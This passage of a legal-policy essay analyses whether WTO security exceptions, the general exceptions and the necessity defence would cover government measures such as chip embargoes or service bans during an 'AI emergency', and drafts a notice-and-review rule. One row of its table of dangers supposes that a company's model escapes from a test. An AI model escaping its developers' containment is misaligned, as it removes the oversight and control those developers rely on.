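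Twelve days later, a different panel ruled on an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It required a situation of "utmost gravity" that amounted to a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. *If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1* (2023) objects that under this test a state can lose because it has not damaged its foreign relations enough. The criticism is good because a government that keeps talking to its rival during a crisis should not have a weaker defence than one that withdraws its ambassador.

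WTO members adopted the 2019 report, but the 2022 rulings remain unadopted because the United States appealed them. The 2019 approach therefore has stronger formal standing, though a later panel need not follow either.

### The American view that each state is its own judge

The United States has never accepted any of this. It reads "which it considers" as covering all of (b), including whether an emergency exists. When the steel rulings came out, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) insisted that the WTO had no authority to second-guess members on national security.

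The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) proposes that WTO members adopt an official interpretation of the security exception. Each state would decide for itself both whether a measure is necessary and whether the circumstances required by the exception exist. If a state invoked the exception, a panel would only note that it had done so. Adopting an interpretation requires the support of three quarters of the members, so the proposal is unlikely to be adopted.

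Washington argues that litigation over security is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential. This prediction is mostly right about large powers, but a rule that lets a state excuse itself just by invoking the security exception would also protect a purely commercial embargo. An American negotiator warned the drafters in 1947 that they could not make the exception so broad that countries would use security as a cover for commercial measures.

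The same negotiator suggested, as a compromise, that a country harmed by a security measure should have the right to seek some redress even if the measure broke no rule. WTO law already allows this through a "non-violation complaint". The state imposing the measure may keep it but may have to offer something in return, such as lower duties on other goods. This would be a reasonable bargain for AI, since a government that truly feared a catastrophe would gladly make such concessions.

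### Would an AI emergency count?

Suppose an international body declares an AI emergency, and the United States then stops all chip sales to China. The declaration would help the American case in three ways. It would be independent evidence that the situation was serious, much as the General Assembly's resolutions were in the Russian case. Its date would let the United States show that it acted during the emergency. Its description of the danger would make it easier to explain the security interest at stake.

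An international declaration of an "AI emergency" would not settle a WTO dispute, because that is different from an "emergency in international relations". A panel would apply the WTO's wording, whatever the declaring body called the event. The table gives rough predictions for four dangers.

| Danger | 2019 approach | 2022 approach |
|---|---|---|
| One state uses a model to attack another's power grid | Very likely an emergency | Likely, if relations come close to breaking down |
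| Criminals use a model to shut hospitals in several countries | Arguable, because public order is at stake | Unlikely |
| A company's model escapes from a test and does little damage | Unlikely | No |
| A rival state trains a much more capable model | Uncertain without serious military tension | Unlikely |

The hospital attack is the hardest case to decide. The 2019 panel counted fighting between a government and private armed groups as armed conflict, so the danger need not come from another state. Widespread failures in hospitals could also amount to general instability. But the panel took "international relations" to mean mainly political dealings between states. If all the governments involved were helping each other catch the criminals, a panel could reasonably find that their relations were good.

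Under the 2022 approach, a declaration could even weaken a state's defence of an embargo. A body acting for many states would issue it, probably with Chinese and American support, and would attach a plan for working together. The steel panel treated that kind of cooperation as a sign that no emergency existed, so the declarations that would do most to solve the problem might be the least useful for defending an embargo.

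For dangers that don't involve conflict between states, a government would have a stronger case under the general exceptions in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV. Both cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, and GATS also covers public order and privacy. Their tests are stricter because a panel considers whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the state discriminated unfairly. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its ban protected public morals, but it lost because it had not shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking bets on horse races. A government that blocked a foreign model but allowed an equally dangerous local one would face the same problem.

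If a panel found that a declaration established an emergency under Article XXI, the United States would not have to show that stopping all chip sales was better than stopping one shipment. Extreme measures would then be almost as easy to defend as mild ones.

### Measures that carry out a Security Council decision

A binding decision of the UN Security Council would make the embargo much easier to defend legally. Part (c) of the exception directly covers measures required by such a decision, so a government would not need to show an emergency in international relations. If the Council ordered all states to stop supplying chips to a named data centre, a government that obeyed would have a complete defence.

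Part (c) protects an embargo only as far as the obligation extends. It doesn't contain the words "which it considers", so a panel could check the embargo against the resolution. If the resolution covered one data centre and a government cut off the whole country, the government would have to defend the rest of the embargo under another clause.

Part (c) probably wouldn't cover measures based on a General Assembly resolution or an advisory AI declaration, because a recommendation creates no obligation. Nor would it cover a duty under a new AI treaty, because that duty wouldn't come from the UN Charter. The treaty's members could promise not to bring WTO cases against each other over measures the treaty required, but countries outside it would keep their WTO rights.

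### What a WTO case is worth in 2026

A government that loses before a WTO panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the blockade has continued for six years. The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so Washington did not have to change its duties.

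Governments still have some options. The EU, China, Japan, Britain and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. China could therefore get a binding ruling on a European ban, but almost certainly not on an American embargo. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent blocks a case in this way. Governments still bring cases against the United States, and a favourable report can be useful in negotiations even if nobody can enforce it. On 24 November 2026, WTO members considered a Brazilian request for a panel on American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

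For a short emergency measure, delay is a bigger problem than the blocked appeals. Ukraine waited almost 31 months for its report. A complaining state must normally allow 60 days for talks before it can request a panel, or 20 days if urgent. A 30-day embargo would end before a panel read the first submission. WTO rulings also require a government to change its measure but not to compensate anyone for past losses. Trade law can put some pressure on a government that keeps an embargo for years, but it gives a government almost no legal reason to hesitate on the first day of an emergency.

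### The defence of necessity

A government that breaks a treaty with no suitable exception might plead necessity, a defence in the general law on when states are responsible for breaches. The UN's International Law Commission set out the accepted conditions in 2001. The state must show that:

- an essential interest faced a grave and imminent peril;
- breaking the obligation was the *only* way to protect that interest;
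- the breach did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned, or of the international community as a whole.

The defence also fails if the treaty rules it out or if the state contributed to the situation, which in practice means substantially.

States rarely succeed when they plead necessity. Hungary tried after it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, citing dangers to water and wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice agreed that the environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the defence because the dangers were still uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and Hungary had helped to create the situation. When Argentina relied on necessity after its economic collapse of 2001, some arbitrators accepted the defence for part of the crisis, and others rejected it on much the same facts.

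A chip embargo would usually fail the necessity test because it is seldom the only way to deal with an AI danger. A brief block on a service that was actively attacking the country's hospitals would be more likely to pass if the developer refused to act and no filter worked. The condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency is awkward for the United States and China in particular. If either government had ignored warnings about a company on its own territory, other states could argue that it had helped cause the emergency.

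A declaration's finding would support this defence, because it would be excellent evidence of a grave and imminent peril. But if the declaration also listed milder measures, that list would be nearly as good evidence that the embargo wasn't the only option, which would weaken the defence. Even a successful plea only suspends the obligation while the peril lasts, and it leaves open whether the state must pay compensation.

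### A draft rule for excess AI measures

Neither the security exceptions nor necessity gives governments much practical guidance during an emergency. WHO's Article 43 does more, because it covers what a state should do at the time. An AI treaty, or an agreement among willing governments, could adapt it like this:

The rules could require a member that goes further than a declaration recommends to notify the declaring body and the affected countries within 24 hours of the measure taking effect. Three experts from countries without a direct stake would review the measure and publish their findings within 14 days of the notice. Other members could not retaliate against a notified measure before the reviewers report. Within seven days, the member would have to publish its reasons and evidence, though it could show secret evidence to the reviewers alone. It would also have to use the least restrictive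 measure reasonably available that would reduce the risk about as much. The measure would end after 30 days unless the member renewed it and published new reasons.

The deadlines are shorter than those in Article 43, whose three-month review would have come long after the 18-day American order against Fable 5 had ended. A government would receive the reviewers' findings about two weeks before it had to decide on renewal.

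The sixth paragraph has no counterpart in the WHO rule. In return for sending the notice, a government gets about two weeks in which the other members hold back. A government that acted in secret would lose that protection.

The third paragraph goes well beyond GATT's security exception, which has no such test, so the members would be promising one another more than the WTO requires. They could add that a WTO panel may use the reviewers' findings as evidence of good faith or the lack of it.

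#### The rule applied to a chip embargo

A declaration might recommend suspending one dangerous training run that a Chinese company is carrying out on rented chips in Malaysia. The United States might instead stop all sales of AI chips to China without setting an end date.

The United States could easily give notice of the ban but would struggle to support it with evidence, because a ban on new sales would not affect a run that already has its chips. The reviewers would almost certainly conclude that asking the data centre to suspend the run was less restrictive and more effective than the ban. The United States could defend a narrower embargo if it showed that the run needed a particular shipment due that month.

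The rule would require the United States to end the embargo after 30 days or publish new reasons for it. The United States could still keep the embargo, and might well do so to preserve its long-term lead over China, but it would then have to defend the embargo as ordinary export policy. That would make it easier for Chinese officials to distinguish the emergency response from the rivalry.

#### The rule applied to a service ban

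Italy's 28-day ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is a useful test because its outcome is known. Suppose a declaration in force at the time had recommended stronger privacy safeguards but no bans.

Italy would have easily met the requirements of the first two paragraphs, since its regulator had published its order and the grounds for it. It would have had more trouble with the third, because milder options were available, such as the limit on new downloads that South Korea later used against DeepSeek. The reviewers would have reported about halfway through the ban. If Italy had followed their advice, its residents could have had the service back two weeks earlier, while the regulator kept some pressure on OpenAI.

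#### What the rule would change

Governments often ignore WHO's requirement to report additional health restrictions. In February 2020 Roojin Habibi and other lawyers wrote in *The Lancet* that at least two thirds of the countries with additional COVID-19 restrictions had not reported them to WHO. Reporting was compulsory and took little work, but governments faced no penalty for failing to do it. A government that wanted to punish a foreign company, or to look tough before an election, would probably ignore a similar requirement for AI.

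The rule would have more effect on governments that acted in haste. Having to publish evidence within a week would give officials a reason to look for it before they acted, and a minister who regretted a ban could let it lapse without publicly reversing it. Other governments would at least know whom to ask for an exemption.

The fifth paragraph would be the hardest to get governments to accept. A US government that won't let WTO panels review its security measures is unlikely to welcome a review by three foreign experts, even if they can't overturn anything. If the drafters have to give something up, they should give up the review and keep the notice and the end date. Neither involves an outside judge, and the end date takes effect even if nobody complains.
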